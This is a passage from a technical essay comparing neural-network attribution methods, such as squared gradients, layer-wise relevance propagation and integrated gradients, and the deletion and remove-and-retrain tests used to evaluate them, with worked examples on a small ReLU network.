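Standardising the inputs is a good practical answer to this objection. Dividing each input by its standard deviation σ_i over a data set changes its score to σ_i²(∂f/∂x_i)², which is the same in any unit. The scores then depend on the data set used to calculate σ_i, but that is often acceptable. Some image networks already require standardised inputs. The pretrained ResNet-18 in Birchfield's notes, for example, needs each colour channel to be normalised by its mean and standard deviation.

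### Passing the score back through the network

The critics' alternative starts from conservation, the requirement that the relevances add up to the score:

Σ_i R_i = f(x)

LRP is designed to meet this requirement one neuron at a time. Each neuron receives a share of the score from the layer above and passes the same amount on to the neurons that feed into it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

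Conservation alone does not determine who gets how much, so LRP also needs a rule for dividing the relevance. Samek and colleagues give a simple one:

R_j = Σ_k [x_j w_jk / (Σ_j′ x_j′ w_j′k + ε)] R_k

Here x_j is the value of neuron j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that neuron k has already received. The product x_j w_jk is what neuron j contributed to neuron k in the forward pass. The denominator sums all contributions to neuron k, with a small number ε to avoid division by zero. Each neuron in the lower layer therefore receives relevance in proportion to its contribution.

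In the three-input network, with ε = 0, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The output starts with its own score, 5. The hidden neurons have the values 2, 1 and 1 and the outgoing weights 4, −4 and 1, so they contributed 8, −4 and 1. These contributions add up to 5, so the neurons receive relevances of 8, −4 and 1.
2. The first two hidden neurons are connected only to x₁. The second also has a bias of −1, but this rule leaves biases out of the division. Both neurons pass all their relevance to x₁, which receives 8 − 4 = 4.
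3. The third hidden neuron received 1 × 1 = 1 from x₂ and 0 × 3 = 0 from x₃. It passes its relevance of 1 to x₂ and nothing to x₃.

The relevances are 4, 1 and 0. They add up to 5, and each equals the amount the score falls when that input is set to zero. They do not depend on the units, because rescaling an input changes its value and its weight in opposite directions. The exact match with the falls in the score is partly luck, because this network adds a part that depends only on x₁ to a part that depends on the other two inputs, and x₃ happens to be zero. Networks that combine their inputs in more complicated ways may not produce an exact match.

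The total stays the same because, with ε = 0, the fractions that divide each neuron's relevance add up to 1. A positive ε loses a little relevance. With the value of 0.01 that Arras and colleagues used, the first step would pass on about 4.99 instead of 5. But with ε at zero, the denominator can become tiny and the relevances huge when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Samek and colleagues describe a second rule that avoids this by dividing positive and negative contributions separately.

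Defenders of the gradient have a strong reply, because LRP depends on how the network computes its function. Rewriting the network with 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) in the brackets, which changed the result of guided backpropagation, also changes the result of LRP. The first two hidden neurons are now zero, and the 4 that x₁ contributed before comes from a bias. Only the third hidden neuron still contributes, so the simple rule gives it the whole score and passes all 5 to x₂. The relevances change from 4, 1 and 0 to 0, 5 and 0, and still add up to f(x).

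Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping biases at zero or below when training a network for use with LRP, which would rule out the rewritten version. The advice is useful for building a new network but doesn't help with one that already has positive biases.

The choice of rule can also bring back the problem with absent inputs, even when the method conserves the score. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues derived a rule for inputs that can take any real value, which divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the squared weights. For the third hidden neuron, which has a value of 1, this rule assigns 0.1 to x₂ and 0.9 to x₃, even though x₃ is zero. This is the same 1-to-9 ratio as the squared gradients.

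### Adding up the scores of a region

Individual pixels are often too small to interpret, so it helps to add up their scores over a larger region. If the method conserves the score, this sum is the part of f(x) that the method attributes to that region, and the sums for non-overlapping regions that cover the whole image add up to f(x).

In a 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues applied this to 20 kinds of object, comparing the relevance inside a box around the object with the relevance outside it. Most of the relevance for aeroplanes and sheep lay inside the box, which suggests that the network relied on the objects themselves. The surroundings played a much larger role for chairs and sofas.

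One can also add up squared gradients over the same regions, but each region's sum is its part of the squared length of the gradient. The sum shows how much of the output variance the region would cause if every pixel had a small, independent error of the same size. The square root of the sum is the fastest rate at which the score can change when only that region changes. For a photograph of a sofa, comparing the sums inside and outside the box would show whether small changes to the sofa or to the room affect the score more, but not how much of the score came from the room.

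In the three-input network, the "region" of x₁ and x₂ has all of the score under LRP's simple rule (5 out of 5), but only 1 out of 10 under sensitivity analysis. Squared gradients are never negative, so a large background can have the same sum as a small object just because it has more pixels. For example, 10,000 background pixels scoring 0.01 each add up to 100, as do 100 object pixels scoring 1 each. LRP relevances can be negative, so a region's sum can be close to zero either because nothing in it matters or because strong evidence for the class cancels strong evidence against it.

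## Whether relevance scores should add up to the network's output

Adding up the relevances of a region only makes sense if all the relevances add up to a known total. Conservation guarantees that total, but not that each input gets the right share. In the three-input network at (2, 1, 0), where f(x) = 5, a method that gave every input 5/3 would conserve the score. It would give the same relevances for any other three-input network with an output of 5, so they wouldn't explain how the network reached that output.

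Rescaling can make squared gradients add up to the network's output. Multiplying each by f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖², which is 5/10 here, turns 0, 1 and 9 into 0, 0.5 and 4.5. These add up to 5, but the heatmap looks the same and x₁ still gets zero. Critics of sensitivity analysis therefore also need to argue for how a method should divide the total.

Relevances can also add up to the correct total when they contain large errors that cancel. For example, 1,000, −1,000 and 5 add up to 5. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes this objection to integrated gradients and proposes No-Cancellation Completeness, which also requires the absolute values of the relevances to add up to the size of the change in the output. This seems too strict. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2), the obvious relevances are 3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5, while the output is 1. A photograph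 can likewise contain strong evidence both for and against a class.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The simplest method that aims at conservation multiplies each derivative by the input's value:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Montavon and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around a root point x̃, an input where the score is zero:

f(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) + higher-order terms

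The first-order terms serve as relevances. They usually add up to only part of the score, because the higher-order terms are not zero.

In a ReLU network without biases, the higher-order terms vanish. Multiplying the input of such a network by any t ≥ 0 multiplies the sum in every neuron, and therefore the output, by t, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Scaling the input by a positive number also never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays the same between x and the origin. As the root point moves along this line toward the origin, the first-order terms approach x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which add up to exactly f(x). Differentiating f(tx) = t·f(x) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives the same result.

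The method does not conserve the score in the three-input network because that network has a bias. The gradient is (0, 1, 3) and the input is (2, 1, 0), so the relevances are 0, 1 and 0. Near this input the network computes 4 + x₂ + 3x₃, and gradient × input leaves out the constant 4, which comes from the bias of −1 in the second hidden neuron and that neuron's outgoing weight of −4. Treating the bias as an extra input gives it a relevance of (−1) × (−4) = 4 and brings the total back to 5, but most of the score is then assigned to something that isn't in the input. Binder accepts such a remainder in his derivation of the method and calls it a bias term that is independent of any input dimension.

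Biases also explain why the simple LRP rule, which gave 4, 1 and 0 for the three-input network, disagrees with gradient × input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that a common version of LRP gives the same relevances as gradient × input if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs. That version includes the bias in the denominator, so the bias takes a share of the relevance. In the three-input network, the second hidden neuron receives 2 from x₁ and −1 from its bias, and has a relevance of −4. It passes −4 × 2/1 = −8 to x₁ and 4 to the bias. The first hidden neuron passes 8 to x₁, which ends up with zero, as under gradient × input. The simple rule gives the bias's share to x₁ instead, which conserves the score.

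Montavon and colleagues tried gradient × input on a convolutional network for handwritten digits. The heatmaps covered the digits more completely than those of sensitivity analysis, but 38% of the total relevance was negative, which they considered far more than the proportion of pixels that were actually evidence against the digit. They attributed this to the root point, which lies near zero and so is too different from the digit to put the explanation in context. A root point closer to the digit would be better, but one may not exist. In their two-dimensional illustration, only two of the seven linear regions had one.

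The 38% is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the method is wrong, since Montavon and colleagues had no independent count of the pixels that were evidence against each digit. They also compared the method with LRP, using a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β, where α − β = 1. The share of negative relevance was zero for α = 1, 5% for α = 2 and 30% for α = 3. Binder points out that β fixes the ratio of negative to total relevance that a neuron passes on, regardless of the neuron's inputs. The analyst thus partly chooses how much negative evidence the heatmap contains. All three settings are meant to conserve the same score, so the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds.

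### What counts as zero

Integrated gradients can capture the contribution of x₁, which the gradient at x₁ = 2 misses. They multiply each input's change from a reference input x̄ by the average derivative along the straight path from x̄ to x:

R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x̄_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate over the path gives f(x) − f(x̄), so the relevances add up to that difference whether or not the network has biases. This form of conservation is called completeness.

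With (0, 0, 0) as the reference, the path for the three-input network runs through the points (2α, α, 0). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which gives an average of 2 and a relevance of 2 × 2 = 4. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 throughout, so x₂ gets 1. The input x₃ doesn't change along the path and gets 0. Other references lead to other answers:

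| Reference | f at the reference | Relevances of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 4, 1, −3 | 2 |

Every row is complete. In the second row, x₁ has no relevance because the output is already flat at the reference value of 1. In the third row, x₃ counts against the class because its value of 0 is low compared with 1. The relevances show what produced the difference from the reference, and the network alone doesn't determine which reference to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including zero, the average of the data, a training example and a blurred copy of the image.

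What an input of zero means depends on how the data are stored. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that make the same predictions, one from pixels stored as numbers from 0 to 1 and the other from the same pixels stored as −1 to 0. Zero therefore means black for the first network and white for the second. The plain gradient gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero did not. Integrated gradients gave matching heatmaps when the reference was a black image in both encodings. In the three-input network, adding 1 to every stored value of x₃ and subtracting 3 inside the neuron to compensate raises the gradient × input relevance of x₃ from 0 to 3 but leaves its squared-gradient score at 9.

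Completeness also constrains only the sum over all inputs. Ancona and colleagues define a broader property, sensitivity-n, which requires the relevances of any n inputs to add up to the change in the output when those inputs are set to zero. Completeness with a zero reference is the case where n is the total number of inputs. Someone who adds up relevances by region might want sensitivity-n to hold for every n, but that is usually impossible.

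The three-input network has a score of 4 + 2 = 6 at (2, −1, 1). Setting x₂ to zero raises the score by 1, so x₂ should get −1. Setting x₃ to zero lowers it by 2, so x₃ should get 2. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 2, but −1 and 2 add up to 1, so no two numbers can meet all three conditions. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare, including integrated gradients and LRP, have the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly. A region's relevance is therefore the share that a method assigns to it, which may differ from the effect of removing the region.

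### What a conserved relevance can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many conserving methods are unreliable guides to how a network responds to changes in an input. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- The method is complete, which here means that the relevances add up to f(x) minus the average output over a chosen set of reference inputs.
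- The method is linear. If the network is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the relevance that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input over the possible subsets of the other inputs.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output depends on input j within some distance δ of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. It assumes that some of the reference inputs have values of input j outside this interval, as a black image normally would. It also assumes that the family of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

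The proof uses networks that depend on input j alone. For such a network, the two properties force the relevance of input j to be f(x) minus the average output at the references. The behaviour inside the interval fixes f(x), but one can still change the function outside the interval, and thereby give the relevance any value. The x₁ part of the three-input network can illustrate this. All three functions below have the value 0 at the reference x₁ = 0 and the value 4 at x₁ = 2:

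| Function of x₁ | Relevance at x₁ = 2 | Slope at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1)] | 4 | 0 |
| 2·ReLU(x₁) | 4 | 2 |
| 5·ReLU(x₁) − 6·ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 4 | −1 |

A user can't tell from a relevance of 4 whether raising x₁ would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A relevance near zero doesn't settle this either, because a function can start high, dip and then rise steeply through the current value. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, any test based only on such a relevance has a detection rate no higher than its false-alarm rate, which is no better than random guessing.

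For purely local questions, the gradient does better than complete and linear methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish an input to which the output is sensitive from one to which it is nearly insensitive, if the changes are small enough. Complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing, however small the changes, because their relevances also depend on the output at a distant reference. Squared gradients are enough for this question because it concerns only the size of the response.

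Srinivas and Fleuret, as Bilodeau and colleagues recount, also showed that a complete method can't depend only on the weights within each linear piece of a network. The score varies within a piece, so relevances that are constant there, such as squared gradients, can't add up to it everywhere.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they consider the simple functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for suitable references, the relevance has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

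Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of small images, training ten networks for each. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether the output rose and how strongly it responded, and tried to predict both from the relevances. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. For integrated gradients, setting the reference to each input's minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, but neither was reliable. The gradient sometimes did much better on the tables, but it was also close to guessing on the images, so these experiments don't support using it to predict the effect of moderate changes to single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network repeatedly on changed inputs instead. They estimate that checking ten pixels for a watermark's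 influence would take roughly 20,000 runs, under their assumptions about how fast the output can change.

A better reply is that the theorem tests whether conserving methods can tell us how the output would change, a question their defenders had separated from what produced the score. In all three rows of the last table, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 4, and the relevance correctly equals that increase. I see no conflict between this result and the theorem, but users often read relevances as showing how the output would change if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio.

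*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) goes further and argues that completeness itself is too restrictive. The paper combines completeness with the requirement that an input which never affects the output gets zero relevance. For a function of a single input, the relevance must then be the function's value at x minus its value at the reference. The paper next adds linearity, meaning that the relevances for a sum of two functions are the sums of the relevances for each. If the function is smooth and the method changes only a little when the function does, the relevances equal gradient × (input − reference) plus a remainder, whose bound grows with the largest curvature of the function.

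Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that the known problems of gradient × input may therefore carry over to every method of this kind. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but sharper corners have greater curvature, so the bound becomes useless as the smoothed network approaches the real one. In the three-input network, integrated gradients from zero give 4, 1 and 0, while gradient × input gives 0, 1 and 0. The first input therefore scores highest under integrated gradients, and the second scores highest under gradient × input.

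They propose keeping linearity and dropping completeness. They define relevances for very simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build up a network's relevances from these. One version gives each input the network's average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary. If the inputs of the three-input network vary uniformly between 0 and 4, the relevances at (2, 1, 0) are 12, 10.5 and 5.5. They add up to 28, although the score is 5. Each has a clear meaning as an average, but one can't read them as parts of this prediction.

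### Adding the same function to every class score

Conservation also assumes that f(x) is a quantity worth dividing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, question this for classifiers that end in a softmax. Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of each score by ∇g. They conclude that class scores and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

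In the earlier two-class example, the three-input network computes the score of one class, and the other class always has a score of 0. Adding 10x₂ to both scores changes the gradient of the first class's score from (0, 1, 3) to (0, 11, 3). The squared-gradient scores become 0, 121 and 9, so x₂ replaces x₃ as the input with the highest score.

Any method that conserves the class score also has to change its relevances here, because the total has changed. The first class score is now 15, so the relevances of integrated gradients from zero become 4, 11 and 0. Adding a constant to every score leaves the gradients unchanged but still changes the total that LRP has to distribute. A constant doesn't affect integrated gradients, because it cancels in f(x) − f(x̄), but adding a function whose value differs between the input and the reference does.

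Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, also expect the problem to extend to LRP. They demonstrated it for Grad-CAM by adding a term to every class score of a large image classifier that depended only on the top-left corner of the network's last pooling layer. The class probabilities and their heatmaps stayed the same, but the heatmaps of the class scores highlighted that corner, whether the image showed a football or a dog.

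Nobody builds ordinary classifiers this way, so the example shows only what is possible. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of normally trained networks look so structured. They hypothesize that a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like, in which case its gradient shows how to make the image more typical of the class. In experiments on small photographs, training networks to model the images better improved the gradient maps. This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that the maps may reflect something other than how the network chooses between classes.

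Both kinds of method can avoid this problem if they are applied to the difference between two class scores, where the added function cancels, instead of to a single class score. In the example, the difference is still the original f(x), so the squared gradients return to 0, 1 and 9 and the integrated gradients to 4, 1 and 0. The user then has to choose the second class, much as integrated gradients require a reference input.

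### Different questions, different totals

Ancona and colleagues separate local attributions, which describe the effect of tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe the effect of an input compared with a reference. They illustrate the difference with two investments that grow into a capital of

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose someone put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment produced $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but only the contributions should add up to the final capital. Ancona and colleagues still believe an explanation should usually be global, meaning that it measures contributions like these. They left absolute gradients out of their comparison because these don't show whether an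 input counts for or against the class.

Binder, too, treats sensitivity and decomposition as separate kinds of explanation. He describes Shapley values as the theoretically optimal decomposition, but only if one can evaluate the network on any subset of its inputs. That is a strong assumption for images, because it's unclear how to remove part of a picture without making the picture implausible.

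Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which requirements one prefers. They want studies to report choices such as the reference and the conservation rule along with the heatmap. This is sensible, but reporting the choices doesn't settle which ones suit a given purpose. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a car detector relies on the road still has to decide what the image would look like without the road.

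## Whether deleting the highest-scoring inputs changes the prediction

The deletion test checks a heatmap by replacing the image's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and running the network again. The tester must first choose what to replace them with. If the highest-scoring pixels matter to the prediction, the class score should fall quickly. Bach and colleagues introduced the test in 2015 for images with black and white pixels, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs the same year.

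### Measuring how fast the score falls

For one image, the test goes as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap for the predicted class.
2. Divide the image into small regions and sort them by score, highest first.
3. Replace the first region with values that carry no information, run the network again and record the class score.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, until L regions are gone.

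Samek and colleagues summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The AOPC is large if the score falls early. Replacing regions in random order also lowers the score, so a useful heatmap has to give a larger AOPC than random order does.

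For the three-input network at (2, 1, 0), squared gradients do worse than a random order does on average. They rank x₃ first, then x₂, then x₁. Setting the inputs to zero in that order takes the score from 5 to 5, 4 and 0. Counting the starting point, the falls from the original score are 0, 0, 1 and 5, which gives an AOPC of 6/4 = 1.5. LRP's simple rule ranks the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, which takes the score to 1, 0 and 0 and gives an AOPC of 3.5. The average over all six possible orders is 2.5.

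### Results for photographs

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. One network classified the ILSVRC2012 photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified the other two sets.

The regions were patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which the researchers filled with colours drawn from a uniform distribution. They replaced 100 patches per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the influence of chance. They compared sensitivity analysis (with the norm over the colour channels instead of the square), LRP, random order and deconvolution. Deconvolution sends a signal back through the network much as backpropagation does, but at each ReLU it removes negative signals rather than the signals at inactive neurons.

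LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat random order. Sensitivity analysis was clearly better than random order on MIT Places, at least for the first replacements, but worse than random order on SUN397, even though the same network classified both collections.

Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The SUN397 photographs differ from the images the network was trained on, so the derivatives describe how the score varies in a region of input space where training has had little effect on the function. LRP and deconvolution depend less on this local variation. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't check it, for example by measuring how far each photograph was from the training data. The same reasoning also raises a problem for the test itself, because an image with dozens of randomly coloured patches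 is unlike the training data too.

Samek and colleagues consider the poor result on SUN397 consistent with earlier findings that tiny changes to an image, computed from the gradient, can make a network choose the wrong class. Those changes alter the whole image in one specific direction, while the test fills a few patches with arbitrary colours. A pixel's derivative can be large even when arbitrary colours at that pixel have little effect.

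The AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues measured it at several stages of training a network on small photographs, it rose with the network's accuracy. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only on the same network. In 2017, Samek and colleagues reported the test on ILSVRC2012 with GoogleNet, a stronger network. The prediction score again fell much faster when inputs were deleted in the order given by LRP than in the order given by sensitivity analysis.

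### Results for text

Deleting a word is simpler than deleting part of a photograph because one can set the word's vector to zero. Arras and colleagues did this in 2016 to test squared gradients and LRP on a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80.19% accuracy. They left out punctuation and numbers and kept the 4,963 test documents that still had at least 100 words. They then computed the scores for the true topic and ran two experiments.

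In documents that the network had classified correctly, deleting the words with the highest squared gradients first reduced accuracy significantly faster than deleting words at random. Deleting the words that LRP scored highest reduced it faster still. This is good evidence that squared gradients identify words that matter to the prediction, although LRP does so more reliably.

They then took the documents that the network had misclassified and deleted the lowest-scoring words first, to see whether this would correct the mistakes. Accuracy rose when the words were ranked by LRP, but ranking them by squared gradients had less effect than deleting words at random. This is to be expected, because squared gradients can't be negative. The lowest LRP relevances are negative and mark words that count against the true topic, while the lowest squared gradients are close to zero and mark words that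 hardly affect the topic's score. The experiment therefore shows that squared gradients can't identify opposing evidence, but it doesn't show that they rank influential words badly.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) repeated both experiments with a recurrent network that read each sentence word by word in both directions. The network rated sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. It rated 46.3% of full sentences correctly and told positive from negative in 82.9% of those that weren't neutral. The researchers deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences with at least ten words.

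Deleting words by LRP score had the strongest effect in both experiments, and deleting them by squared gradient again did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences. The highest-scoring words for the class "very positive" help to explain why. Under sensitivity analysis they included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", which carry a lot of meaning but are not positive. Under LRP they included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous".

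The study also compared two versions of LRP. One made the relevances add up to the score by distributing the biases' contributions among the inputs, while the standard version assigned part of the relevance to the biases. The standard version did slightly better in the deletion test, so strict conservation can't be the reason for LRP's advantage over squared gradients.

### Retraining after deletion

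The score may fall because the deleted pixels carried information the network needs, or because the damaged image is unlike the images it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They took photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% when no pixels were replaced. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it.

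The remove and retrain (ROAR) procedure retrains the network as part of the test. It scores every pixel in the training and test images, replaces the highest-scoring ones with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. If the ranking is good, the new network should be less accurate than the original.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial problem with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, to show the benefit of retraining. They deliberately chose the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative inputs at the top. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

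Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent after the removal of 90% of the pixels, so lower numbers mean a better ranking:

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
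| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Average of squared gradients over 15 noisy copies | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing random pixels or pixels chosen by an edge filter that doesn't use the network. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also did worse than random at this level.

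This result does not apply directly to sensitivity analysis, because the pixels were ranked by signed gradients. A pixel with a strongly negative derivative was therefore among the last removed, however much it affected the score. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking the pixels, the result was slightly better than random. They concluded that the size of a derivative may be a much better indicator of a pixel's importance than its sign.

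Squaring the gradients and then averaging them gave by far the best rankings in the table. Hooker and colleagues made 15 copies of each image, added random noise to each copy, squared each copy's gradients and averaged the squares. Squaring has to come first because derivatives of opposite sign cancel when averaged. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, the average is 0, but the average of the squares is 9. Averaging the signed gradients, a method called SmoothGrad, did worse than a single gradient. On the bird and food photographs, networks retrained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were less than two percentage points below their accuracy on intact images.

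Such a small loss suggests that the retrained networks had other clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a heatmap traces the outline of a bird, deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the ordinary deletion test measures one particular network, while remove and retrain is more an indication of whether a method finds the key features of the data set. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they explain one network and evaluate another, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may have contained the same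 information.

### Why blurry maps do well

The large advantage of averaged squares over single squared gradients may partly come from the shape of the area removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that deleting the pixels with the highest averaged squares removed whole objects, while the other methods led to the deletion of pixels scattered across the image. A network can often reconstruct a scattered pixel from its neighbours, which it can't do for a whole object.

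Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how the shape of the removed area affects accuracy. They removed half of each photograph in a bird species dataset, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy with the scattered pixels removed and 28.2% with the rectangle removed. Neither choice depends on the network, so a heatmap method could get a good result by removing compact areas anywhere in the image.

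They then blurred heatmaps from several methods, including squared gradients, with a standard filter. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons under remove and debias (ROAD), a variant of the test that aims to reduce such distortions. Among the unblurred maps, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed.

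In a small example from the same paper, a map can improve its result while losing all its information about the network. The example has two random binary inputs and a label that always equals the first. A map that correctly shows which input a network uses will sometimes point to the second, and removing that input leaves the label easy to predict. A map that always points to the first input gets a perfect result, but it is the same for every network.

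This doesn't prove that the averaged squares are poor explanations. Blurring can't add information, but it can make existing information easier to use, for instance by evening out random differences between neighbouring pixels. But the table isn't reliable evidence of how much better the averaged squares explain the network, because part of the difference may come from the shape of the removed area.

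### What takes the place of the deleted pixels

Samek and colleagues compared four replacements on SUN397: uniformly random colours, random colours that matched the statistics of the photographs, the average colour at each location, and a blurred version of the original patch. They tested each one in two separate runs, replacing the most relevant patches first in one and the least relevant first in the other. A good replacement should produce a large gap between the curves from the two runs, and both kinds of random colour did. Blurring removed little information, and average colours also had little effect on the network's predictions. But this comparison used only LRP heatmaps, so it doesn't show which replacement is fairest for comparing LRP with other methods.

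The choice of replacement value can reverse the result. Suppose an analyst replaces each input of the three-input network with its data-set average instead of zero, and the averages are (3, 1, −1). Changing x₁ from 2 to 3 has no effect because the output is flat there, and x₂ already equals its average. Only replacing x₃ lowers the score, from 5 to 4.

| Order of deletion | AOPC with zeros | AOPC with averages |
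|---|---|---|
| Squared gradients (x₃, x₂, x₁) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Random | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP's simple rule (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 3.5 | 0.25 |

With zeros, LRP does best and squared gradients do worst. With averages, it's the other way round.

The problem also affects real networks. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran the deletion test with nine replacements on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. For both networks, the ranking of the methods depended so much on the replacement that the paper calls the test unreliable. *MambaLIFT* (2026) sensibly chose the average colour in advance as the replacement for its main test, then repeated the test with blurred pixels.

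### Does the test favour methods that explain the value?

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to an input, but deleting the input is a large change. The squared gradient of zero for x₁ in the three-input network is therefore correct, but useless for predicting the effect of deleting x₁. Methods that explain the score itself compare the input with some neutral state, which is much closer to deletion.

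The AOPC also counts only falls in the score as a success. Replacing x₃ with a random number between 0 and 4 raises the score by 6 on average. This large effect confirms that the network is sensitive to x₃, but it lowers the AOPC. Samek and colleagues chose this criterion deliberately, because they consider a region relevant if replacing its content arbitrarily reduces the score.

They also deny that the test favours LRP. It assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, an assumption that doesn't depend on the conservation rule behind LRP. They think the test even puts LRP at a slight disadvantage, because a score of zero probably doesn't mean maximal uncertainty in these networks.

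The reply is convincing about conservation. The AOPC doesn't require relevances to add up, and the version of LRP that conserved the score did slightly worse in the sentiment study. But the reply doesn't address the size of the change. Samek and colleagues write that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem", which would explain a poor result even if the derivatives were perfectly accurate.

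*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a case where a test measures the same thing as the method it evaluates. Value Zeroing scores each part of a text by setting its features to zero and measuring the change in the prediction. If a deletion test also measures the change in probability, Value Zeroing should in theory get the best possible result, because its scores already measure that change.

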